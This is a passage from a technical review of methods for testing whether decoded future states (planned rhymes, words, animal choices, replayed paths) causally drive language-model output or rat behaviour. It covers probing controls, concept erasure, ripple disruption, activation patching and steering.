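Voita and Titov's results for a similar comparison show why the amount of training data matters:

| Activations | Part-of-speech accuracy | Online description length |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer only | 91.3% | 462,000 bits |
| Random layer above it | 95.7% | 294,000 bits |
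| ELMo's trained first layer | 97.8% | 192,000 bits |

Training adds only 2.1 percentage points of accuracy over random weights, but it shortens the description by about a third. The random-weight baselines keep ELMo's trained input layer, so the comparison measures only the effect of training the contextual layers. A network with random weights throughout would probably be a weaker baseline.

A probe may score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one even if training added something. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe on ELMo's second layer beat the one on the random network by 0.3 percentage points, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the random network's probe. Word identity was easier to decode from the random network, so the two probes may have reached nearly the same score in different ways.

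If a probe predicts the end of a couplet much better from a trained network than from its untrained copy, that does not show that the trained network plans. Training makes sound, grammar and topic easier to decode, and all three help to predict the ending, so the probe would do better on the trained network even if that network chose each word only when it was due. A better comparison for planning might be a model trained on the same text with the myopic method, which does not reward preparation for later tokens.

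A sufficiently powerful probe can make even an untrained network appear to contain the structure in question. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a complex enough mapping matched randomly initialised networks to whatever causal model the researchers wanted to find. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend starting with simple probes and carefully checking any result that appears only with a nonlinear probe.

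### Two-layer probes that found no clear horizon

A high-capacity probe does not always score high. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (September 2025) includes an experiment on a 24-layer model with about 0.3 billion parameters, trained on sequences from a formal grammar. Nonlinear two-layer probes received the hidden states from every layer and every prompt position, and a separate probe was used for each distance ahead to predict the token there.

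The probes clearly beat chance only for the next token. Beyond that, accuracy hardly changed with distance. Other probes were trained to predict the model's future hidden states, and their error was also about the same at every distance. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

With 1,024 numbers per state and prompts of up to 24 tokens, each probe had nearly 590,000 inputs. The paper suggests its nonlinear probes set an upper limit on what linear ones could extract. This holds for the best possible probe of each kind, but not for probes trained on limited data. A nonlinear probe may overfit and miss a simple rule that a well-regularised linear probe would find. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence that the model held no information about later tokens.

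For their main results, the researchers instead used the mutual information between compressed versions of the activity. A separate network reduced all the prompt's hidden states to one of 256 codes, and another reduced the final-layer state behind each later token to one of 64. They trained these networks only to reconstruct the hidden states, without any information about which later token went with which prompt. They then calculated the mutual information from how often each pair of codes occurred together.

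On the grammar, in a smaller model, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first. On the path-finding task, the researchers also compared two routes the model had not taken, one correct and one a dead end. The summary of the prompt had 7.6 times as much information about the correct route as about the dead end when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. The model may have worked out both correct routes, or the summary may only pick out the goal's neighbours, which appear beside the goal in the prompt. Each correct route passes through one of those neighbours, so picking them out would also favour the correct route.

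One reason the paper gives for avoiding probe scores is that some targets are easier to predict than others. If a target is always zero, a probe predicts it perfectly, even though the activations contain no information about it. Subtracting the probe's loss from the target's entropy solves this problem with raw accuracy, because a constant target has zero entropy.

Compression also discards information. For the shorter paths, the average prompt produced 591,360 numbers, which the network replaced with one of 256 codes. The typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. The code could easily omit a plan stored in a small part of the activity. The researchers therefore use the measure only to compare conditions within an experiment. Those comparisons are useful, but a low value cannot rule out a plan.

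### Decoders that assume continuous movement

Some neural decoders contain assumptions about the answer before they see any spikes. A state-space decoder, for example, combines the spikes in each time bin with a rule for how the decoded position may change:

P(xₖ | spikes so far) ∝ P(spikesₖ | xₖ) · Σ P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) P(xₖ₋₁ | earlier spikes)

The first factor comes from the cells' place fields. P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) is the movement rule, and the sum runs over all possible previous positions. When a bin contains few spikes, the movement rule largely determines the decoded position. Suppose one spike indicates 50 cm and another, 20 milliseconds later, indicates 65 cm. A decoder whose rule favors continuous movement, and that uses later spikes as well as earlier ones, can produce a smooth path between them even if no cell fired for the places in between.

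Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, built such a decoder with options similar to those in Wu and Wei's model. It allowed three kinds of movement: stationary, continuous in short steps, and fragmented, which can jump anywhere on the track and so gives the decoder an alternative to a smooth path. The decoder used 2-millisecond time steps, and continuous movement could reach speeds of about 25 metres per second. At each time step, the decoder assumed a 98% chance that the current kind of movement would continue.

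They applied it to 25,844 ripple events from 10 rats on a W-shaped track. They classified an event if one kind of movement, or a mixture of continuous movement with one of the others, reached a probability of 0.8 at some point. 89% of events met this criterion, and 86% of all events contained what they called spatially coherent content, meaning stationary or continuous movement or a mixture of the two. Only 17% contained a stretch of purely continuous movement. When they tested the classified events with the older method of fitting a straight line, about 12% were significant.

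To test whether the decoder itself was producing the movement, Denovellis and colleagues refitted it with false positions. They paired all the spikes from when the rat was running with positions drawn at random, with replacement, from those the rat had occupied, which destroyed the relation between firing and place. They then applied the refitted decoder to the original ripple events, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times for each of two sessions from different rats. It classified only 9% of events, so the movement rules alone rarely produce a confident classification. The decoded position also became much less certain, with the stretch of track needed to contain 95% of the probability growing from 55 to 229 cm in one session and from 72 to 231 cm in the other.

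Random positions make an easy test, however, because they leave the decoder with almost no place fields. A decoder with a wrong but orderly map could still turn bursts of spikes into a smooth path. Denovellis and colleagues ran a stricter shuffle that changed the order of the rat's runs and shifted the positions along them, while preserving the local correlations between spikes. The share of events with coherent content fell from 99% to 71% in one session and from 95% to 63% in the other.

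The drop shows that the real map matters, but most events in these two sessions would have counted as coherent even with a scrambled map. The evidence for real spatial content is therefore the drop of about 30 percentage points, rather than the headline figure, together with the greater precision of the decoded positions. Coherent events covered 29 and 26 cm of track with the real map, and 52 and 53 cm with the scrambled one. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 does not address the problem, because a wrong map can also produce a confident answer.

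Denovellis and colleagues' decoder estimates the position at each moment from spikes before and after it, which is reasonable for describing a replay that has already finished. In a study of whether activity predicts a choice, later spikes would cause the same problem as a wide averaging window, so the decoder should use only spikes recorded before the turn began.

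## Removing the decoded information

A decoder can pass every test described so far and still read information that the network or animal never uses. One way to check is to remove that information and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed this test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

### Projecting a property away

Amnesic probing starts with a property that a linear probe can decode, and has four steps:

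1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the space that the probe cannot read, where its scores are the same for every input.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project again, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure the change in its output.

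The first three steps are known as iterative nullspace projection. If W holds the probe's weights, with one independent row per label, the projection is

h′ = Ph, where P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

Multiplying h′ by W always gives zero, so the old probe gives the same output for every input. For a single direction w of length 1, the formula reduces to h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Suppose the hidden state at a couplet's line break has just two entries. The first is about 1 if the model plans to end on "warm" and −1 if it plans "night". The second is 1 if the topic is winter and −1 otherwise. Most of the winter couplets end in "warm", so a probe for the rhyme learns to use both entries, with w = (0.8, 0.6). For a typical "warm" couplet, h = (1, 1) and w·h = 1.4, so

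h′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16)

The projection was meant to remove the rhyme, but it also shrank the topic entry from 1 to 0.16. A typical "night" couplet ends up at (0.12, −0.16). The two rhymes still differ slightly, so a second probe may predict the rhyme better than chance. A second round of projection would then remove the only direction left, and every hidden state would become (0, 0). If the model now writes a worse line, the loss of the topic may be the only reason.

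### Two controls

Elazar and colleagues ran two controls for this kind of damage. The first removes the same number of random directions. If that harms the output as much as removing the property does, there is no evidence that the network uses the property. The second gives the true labels back. The researchers represent each label as its own vector of 32 numbers, attach it to the altered activations, and retrain the final word-prediction step. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. If it doesn't, the projection removed something else that mattered.

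One study tested BERT's last layer on six grammatical properties, measuring how often the model still produced the correct word after the decoded information was removed. The model's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With true labels restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
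| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

(Attaching the labels to unaltered activations also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means 97% or 98%.)

The probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). This correlation is weak evidence, because with only six properties it would have had to be about 0.89 or more to be significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, since it shows that a probe can decode information that the next step doesn't need.

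Erasing information at one layer may have no effect even if an earlier step needs that information. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from each layer of BERT in turn while it predicted hidden words from context. Erasing phrase boundaries harmed the predictions most in the middle layers. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

The pattern of errors can be more informative than the overall accuracy. After the researchers removed the 12 part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on hidden determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if the model had lost information about word classes.

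### Removing fewer directions

Repeated projection removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to hide the dependency labels. Two newer methods remove far fewer directions. For each label, mean projection takes the average activation, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. It does not require training a probe.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, calculates the smallest change that removes every linear trace of the property. For a property with a single numerical value, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the formula as

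r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

Here μ is the average activation, Σ holds the covariances among the entries of x, and σ holds the covariance of each entry with the property. The term σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear prediction of how far the property is from its average. LEACE subtracts the part of the activation that varies with this prediction, so the edited activations have no covariance with the property.

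*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the three methods on three of the original properties. The table shows the percentage of words correct, again starting from 94%.

| | Dependency | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
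| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than the original method, repeated projection, so repeated projection gave no evidence that BERT uses them. Both newer methods did give such evidence. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% every time with the newer methods, but to only 87% for dependencies with repeated projection. The figures are from single runs, although the researchers repeated some of the runs and report similar results.

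The failure is partly due to the control. For dependencies, it removed 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves nothing. For the 45 tags, it removed 765, which leaves three dimensions. The directions that repeated projection finds overlap much more. In a parallel experiment with hidden words, removing 738 of them lowered the number of independent dimensions by only 425. A fairer control would remove as many dimensions as repeated projection does. But removing 425 dimensions to hide 41 labels is still a serious fault in repeated projection, since LEACE needs to remove no more than 41.

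With the newer methods the control has the opposite weakness. Removing a few dozen random directions out of 768 lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so almost any direction with some function will appear to matter by comparison. Directions learned from meaningless labels are a harder test. Elazar and colleagues tried this with the random word labels of a control task, and removing those directions did more damage than removing random ones but less than removing the real property. They rejected it as a control because the labels follow word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before with shuffled, random and orthogonal directions. Subtracting the real direction once lowered a small model's accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, while subtracting the others had little effect. The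 experiment was designed to test whether the real direction caused the model's errors, in which case removing it should have raised accuracy.

Restoring the labels is a poor control for a future state, because the labels can improve predictions enough to hide a lot of other damage. If the property is the word that will end the line, restoring it gives the network the answer. Even the part of speech of a hidden word is a strong hint. With the 12 tags restored, BERT predicted 66% of hidden words, compared with 57% before anything was removed.

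Alternatively, one can test the altered network on a task that doesn't need the removed property. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove syntax from a translation model, then tested it on translating single words, which it did only slightly worse than before. One could check whether the couplet model still writes a grammatical line on the right topic after losing the rhyme information.

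### What survives erasure

The first check is to train a new probe on the altered activations. Testing the old probe isn't enough, as *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) explains for edits that shrink a direction without deleting it. A new probe can recover the same predictions by using larger weights.

Information can remain in nonlinear form even when a newly trained linear probe performs at chance. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier identified a two-valued attribute with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it. Methods that also target nonlinear traces reduced accuracy to about 54%, but even the one that removed the fewest dimensions removed 36 of the 300, compared with one for LEACE. The network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use the information that LEACE leaves behind.

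Repeated projection can also miss linear information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it on activations that distinguish correct from incorrect answers in five models. After 32 rounds, probes still had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75, while a method that learns a single projection lowered the AUC to about 0.5. Overfitting may be part of the reason. Before any removal, the GPT-2 probe had an AUC of 1.00 on its training data but only 0.77 on new data, so some of what the projection removed was noise.

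A network can rebuild a property after erasure. The astronomy study erased a measure of an object's spatial extent from the output of an early layer, which reduced the R² (share of variance explained) of a newly trained probe from 0.90 to zero. One attention step later, the measure was nearly as decodable as it was without the erasure. BERT also recovered parts of speech when the word was visible. After Elazar and colleagues erased them from one of the first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. Erasing the property again at every layer prevents this recovery but does more damage to everything else.

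Copies at other positions cause the same difficulty. *What's the plan?* (2026) blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of a couplet's first line, to the line break, or to both. With one blocked, the model still planned its rhymes well, although not quite as well as normal. With both blocked it could no longer do the task. Erasing a planned rhyme at the line break alone could therefore leave the output unchanged even if the model normally reads it there. (Blocking both positions doesn't isolate the plan either, because it also hides the sound that the second line has to match.)

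A null result is easier to interpret when another intervention does change the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small networks trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, the distance between them, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next ruined performance. The networks were therefore sensitive to at least one kind of interference, although blocking attention is a different operation from removing a direction.

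### Erasing a future word

Most erasure studies concern properties of the current text. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) come close to erasing a future state. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model has not yet written, as in the earlier "accountant" example.

They first found a direction d in the models' word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. It follows sound and not spelling, because it classified nearly all exceptions such as "hour" and "university" correctly. After they removed d once, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could tell the two groups apart. They then trained a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the state from which the model predicts the noun. In late layers, the correct noun was among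 the map's top five candidates about 90% of the time. Running the map backwards turned d into a direction s in the earlier hidden state, which they edited as follows:

h̃ = h − (h·s)s + αs

The first two terms erase the forecast sound, and the last term adds the average value for the opposite article. In the best layers, this switched the model's choice between "a" and "an" in roughly 84% to 90% of cases.

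The effect is large, but it may not depend on the model's forecast of the noun. The article almost always agrees with the noun's first sound, so a map trained to predict the noun can rely on the article the model has already chosen. Direction s could therefore mostly represent the article decision, much as the rhyme probe in the two-entry example picked up the topic. The strongest effects came in late layers, where that decision should be nearly complete. Removing the article decision first, and then testing whether s still predicts the noun's sound, would help separate the decision from the forecast.

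Adding the opposite value makes this a form of steering as well as erasure. There is good reason to add it when neither of a state's two values means absence, as with a coming left or right turn. Erasing the turn leaves the network halfway between left and right, a state it may never enter by itself, and a strange output might only reflect that. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to a task about diseases, because there a value of zero means that a symptom is absent.

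Researchers can also remove the components that handle a future state. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen weakened features that help time the rhyme, and the models rhymed much less often. Strengthening the same features made all but the smallest models rhyme more than two tokens early. These features seem to control when the model rhymes, so the drop in rhyming does not show that the model had already selected a word.

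*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) disabled attention heads that follow how a particular piece can move, at a square involved in a later move. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5, which cuts the odds to less than a quarter. Disabling heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. These controls are much stricter than random directions because they disable the same kind of component. But the heads probably also have simpler functions, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the drop may be unrelated to future moves.

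### Silencing ripples

Experimenters can detect one of the ripples that often accompany replay in a rat's hippocampus and cut it short with an electrical pulse, but they can't project a single direction out of the hippocampus's activity. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) found that interrupting ripples after training made rats worse at a spatial task. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples in awake rats that were learning to alternate between the outer arms of a three-arm maze. The rats learned more slowly, specifically on the runs where they had to choose an arm.

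The pulse might disturb the animal, so the usual control delivers the same pulse a little after the ripple. This serves the same purpose as the random directions in amnesic probing, since it causes a similar disturbance without removing the event of interest. Brain experiments have no equivalent of restoring the labels, as amnesic probing does.

*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) used the delayed pulse, 150 to 250 milliseconds after detection, in three tasks with five rats each. The rats already knew the rules but had to learn new locations on every trial or every day.

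| Task | Measure | Ripples disrupted | Delayed pulse | No pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the four arms not visited earlier in the trial | Trials without errors | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Find and return to the day's four rewarded arms | Visits per trial | 4.42 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Visit four arms in the day's order | Correct visits | 85% | 87% | 85% |

None of these differences was significant. If replay just before a choice normally guides that choice, the disruption should have caused errors. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that awake ripples instead support learning over hours or longer, which would explain why they mattered for Jadhav's rats, which were learning a new rule over several days.

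Several limitations weaken this result as evidence against planning. Detecting a ripple took about 37 milliseconds, by which time a third of a long ripple or 58% of a shorter one had passed. Three quarters of the ripples were shorter ones, so the pulse usually arrived more than halfway through. None of the three tasks was a positive control, a task that disruption is known to impair, although the same method had impaired memory for highly rewarded places in an earlier study. The estimates also do not rule out a real effect. For the first task, the 99% confidence interval with disruption ran from 57% to 77%.

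Positive results are also hard to interpret, because a delayed pulse controls for the disturbance but not for its timing. Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, showed rabbits a bright light just after ripples. The light left the ripples intact, but learning was particularly poor, and worse than when the light came at times unrelated to brain activity. The moments after a ripple may therefore also matter for learning, and a pulse that cuts off a ripple disturbs them too.

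*Hippocampal Offline Reactivation Consolidates Recently Formed Cell Assembly Patterns during Sharp Wave-Ripples* raises the same concern about electrical pulses and instead uses light to silence neurons during ripples. The silencing disrupted the later return of activity patterns from a new environment but not from a familiar one. This comparison is a useful control because a nonspecific effect of the light should have disrupted both. However, the experiment concerns how patterns persist, not what an animal chooses next.

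All these methods remove the whole event. A silenced ripple may have contained the path to the left arm, the path to the right arm, a path from yesterday or no path. The pulse also removes the signal that the ripple would have sent to the rest of the brain. A worse choice afterwards therefore shows that something in the event mattered, but not that the decoded future did. Joshi and colleagues' disruption of theta has the same limitation.

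### Removing one kind of content

To test the content, an experimenter has to decode each event as it happens and disrupt only some of them. Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-Specific Disruption of Hippocampal Replay Leads to Selective Memory Deficit*, did this with rats that had learned goal locations in two environments. They disrupted reactivation of only one environment, and the rats later had trouble recalling the goals in that environment alone. The other environment is a much better control than a delayed pulse, because any general effect of stimulation should have harmed both memories.

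The information had apparently survived the disruption. ISTA's *librarian of memory*, an article from the researchers' institute, reports that the same neuronal pattern returned when the animals relearned the task. The researchers concluded that the disruption had prevented retrieval, not storage. Behaviour can therefore fail while the information is still in the brain. Similarly, a network's output can fail because a projection damaged something other than the information it was meant to remove.

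The experiment concerned memory. To test planning, researchers could disrupt only the sequences that run towards the left arm in some trials and only those that run towards the right arm in others, then compare the rat's next choices. If the decoded path guides the choice, the two kinds of disruption should affect the choice differently.

Some of the technology exists. *RealtimeDecoder* describes software that decodes the location represented in the hippocampus within tens of milliseconds. Its developers used it to reward a rat whenever its hippocampus represented a chosen distant location. The reward depended on the decoded location but did not remove the activity representing it. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* demonstrates light stimulation guided by the current state of a population of cortical neurons in mice choosing between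 two textures. The method can disrupt a pattern of activity, or add one when activity for the correct choice is missing.

Timing remains the hardest part. Deceuninck and Kloosterman needed 37 milliseconds to detect a ripple, and recognising which path it follows takes longer because it requires more spikes. An experimenter who waits to be more certain of the content therefore has less of the event left to remove.

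## Testing whether the decoded future drives a network's output

Erasing a planned rhyme from a language model can spoil its next line for reasons unrelated to rhyme. A more specific test is to replace the planned rhyme with a different one and check whether the model writes the replacement. If "night" replaces "warm", general damage to the model may well stop the line from ending on "warm", but it will rarely make the line end on "night".

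### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. In the couplet case, suppose the line "The fire had died before the storm," leads a model to plan "warm". The researcher chooses a second line, the donor, that leads it to plan a different ending. "The lamp gave out its final light," might lead it to plan "night". The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the donor line and save the hidden state at the line break in one layer.
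2. Run the model on the original line, and overwrite the state at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the couplet, and repeat this for many random samples.
4. Compare how often the second line rhymes with the donor line with how often this happens without the swap.

The word "storm" stays in the text, so the model can still attend to it at every later token. If the model ends on "night" anyway, the state at the line break affected the output more than "storm" did.

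A swap at the last word of the first line is harder to interpret. In early layers, the hidden state there holds little beyond the word itself, so replacing it is much like editing "storm" in the prompt. The output would reflect that edit whether the model plans ahead or improvises.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. A common choice is the difference between two averages:

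h̃ = h + α(h̄_night − h̄_warm)

Here h̄_night and h̄_warm are the average states over many first lines that lead to each ending, and α sets the strength.

In the earlier example, where the state has one entry for rhyme and one for topic, the original couplet has the state (1, 1), for "warm" and winter. Patching in the state of a donor on another topic, (−1, −1), changes the topic along with the rhyme. Averaging alone does not solve this. If 80% of the "warm" couplets and 20% of the "night" couplets are about winter, the average states are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), and steering with α = 1 moves the original state to (−1, −0.2). Matching the two sets of lines for topic solves this.

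The strength of the intervention can also cause a problem. With α = 1.5, a typical value, the state becomes (−2, −0.8). The rhyme entry is then twice as large as it ever is in normal use, so the network may respond in ways it normally wouldn't.

### Two conditions for planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen require a plan to meet two conditions. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a word at least two tokens ahead causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word.

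They illustrate the difference with a model that reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". By the time it has read "Texas", the model may already represent Austin. If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the first condition holds. The second condition requires the representation to also cause the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because a model that didn't represent the capital would write "is" too. If the model still writes "is" after the representation is removed, it has only retrieved a fact early.

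The "accountant" sentence, which requires a choice between "a" and "an", is a better candidate. Hanna and Ameisen looked for representations of the noun using transcoders, auxiliary networks that express part of a layer's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. When a model had produced the right article, they set the noun's features to zero. When it had produced the wrong one, they multiplied those features by five. Where the right article was "an", zeroing the features made the models worse at producing it, and amplifying them made the models much better. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", which the models tend to produce anyway.

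As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these features was occasionally harmful, but multiplying them did not help.

They also tested a simpler explanation, that an "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" just because the two have similar vectors. They changed the noun's features while holding all the others at their normal values. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

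Only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Smaller models could sometimes work out the later word, but it did not influence their choice of the earlier one. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is", yet they went on to give the right number, as in "are 1 dog".

### A probe signal in many models, an effect in one

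Ma and Rui ran probes and swaps on the same 14 models, which came from three families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. To measure what was special about the line break, they compared the accuracy of probes at the line break and at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the largest model in each family showed a clear gap, but models of up to 8 billion parameters did not.

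The swaps used five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions drawn per pair at each layer. The words to be rhymed in each pair were close in meaning: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. This is a useful precaution because the donor then changes the sound much more than the topic.

At the line break, the swap had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. Its best rate was 63%, at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In each of the other 13 models, the interval for the best layer's rate reached no higher than 21%.

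Swapping the states in all layers at once gave the same contrast:

| Model | Donor's rhyme after swap at last word (%) | Donor's rhyme after swap at line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The probes fail on ordinary prose, which shows that distant words are not decodable in every kind of text. But this control does not test whether the couplet probes rely on the word to be rhymed.

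Ma and Rui tested whether any disturbance would redirect the rhyme by replacing the hidden state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about sunny weather. Both replacements gave rates near zero, with no interval extending above 0.17. But Ma and Rui report these controls only for the last word of the first line, where the genuine swap reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B on one pair. The controls would have been more useful at the line break, because the main claim is about that position. Their absence there is not too serious, because the score counts only the donor's rhyme, which a general disturbance would not be expected to produce. Swapping the comma just before the line break in Gemma-3-27B also had almost no effect.

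As a further control, Ma and Rui tested whether specific attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and tested the top five with a two-stage method called path patching. First, they ran the original line with only the last word's state taken from the donor, and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the original line again, replacing only those heads' outputs at the line break with the saved ones. Any change in the rhyme must therefore have come from information that those heads moved from the last word to the line break. The donor's rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, nine tenths of the rate for the full swap. It never appeared when random sets of heads were patched instead.

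The same heads carry information from the last word of the first line, so the state at the line break may contain only the sound that the next line has to match, rather than a chosen word. The swap would redirect the rhyme just as well if the state held "-ight" and the model picked the word when it reached the end of the second line.

Ma and Rui did not compare their probe with one given only the identity of the word to be rhymed. Their closest comparison was a probe on the hidden state at that word, which also predicted the ending well. They acknowledge that information about the rhyme might accumulate passively at the line break. The swap shows that Gemma-3-27B can use this information, but it cannot show whether the model has already chosen an ending for the second line or has only retained information about the first.

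In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered models at the line break between "night" and "light", which rhyme, so the sound to be matched stayed the same. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between different rhymes could. The larger model therefore seems to represent something more specific than a sound, though it could be a topic rather than a particular word. The vectors came from first lines written to suggest one word or the other, and lines that suggest "night" probably differ in subject from lines that suggest "light". The test also used only one first line.

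Ma and Rui calculated their interval by resampling the five pairs 10,000 times, but five pairs allow only 126 different samples. The 63% is also the best result from 62 layers, which biases it upwards. A steering check, using ten rhyme families with 100 training lines each, strengthens the evidence for the contrast between models. In layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions. Steering had no detectable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

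The study covers one task and scores only the rhyme. The prompts for the swaps supply the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so the model could not change the line's opening to suit the new ending. The result therefore supports forward planning at most and does not test backward planning.

### Animals in a story

Rhyme is an unusually tight constraint. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about looser properties of a whole response. They trained probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six things:

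- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a piece of reasoning
- which animal a story would introduce
- which option the model would choose after explaining itself
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The probes beat chance on all six in instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept some of their accuracy on prompts from a different dataset, so they had not learned only the quirks of one dataset. Probes scored higher on larger models in the same family.

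Dong and colleagues call this planning, under a definition that includes any non-trivial prediction from the prompt. Some of their results have an obvious alternative explanation. A probe could predict the length of a response from the kind of question, because a question about the causes of a war calls for a longer answer than a question about a date. The researchers say more research is needed to determine whether these representations influence the response.

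To study that question, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to continue with one sentence that introduced a new animal. From 1,000 stories, they kept those with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the animal from the model's state at the last token of the prompt.

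The probing result largely replicated. On Llama-3-8B, which the original study also used, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. (F1 combines the share of each class's cases that a probe finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.) Probes on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and those on the other models stayed below 0.5.

Next, they paired each prompt with a random donor prompt that had led to a different animal, and replaced the prompt's last-token states in all layers with the donor's. The first word of the continuation then matches the donor's, and every later token that attends to that position uses the donor's states. If the probe had found the model's choice of animal, the donor's animal should have appeared.

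It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Some of those changes may have come from the new first word, since a sentence that opens differently can easily end up with a different animal.

Hanna and Ameisen add two caveats. The swap worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only model they shared with the original study, than in the other models. A model might also store its choice in several places, and replacing it in only one would then have little effect. The models still had access to the story's first sentence, and if it mentions a pond, a model can infer a duck from that without using the last token of the prompt.

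They also have another reason to doubt that the models were planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, and many animals could be small and curious. Nothing before "fox" prepares for it, so the second condition probably fails. This use of the condition is debatable, because a model could choose a fox in advance and still write "small, curious", which suits a fox as well as any other animal. The condition would exclude that case even though the model had chosen early. The generic wording does show that this task is a poor place to look for backward planning, whether or not the models do it.

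### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

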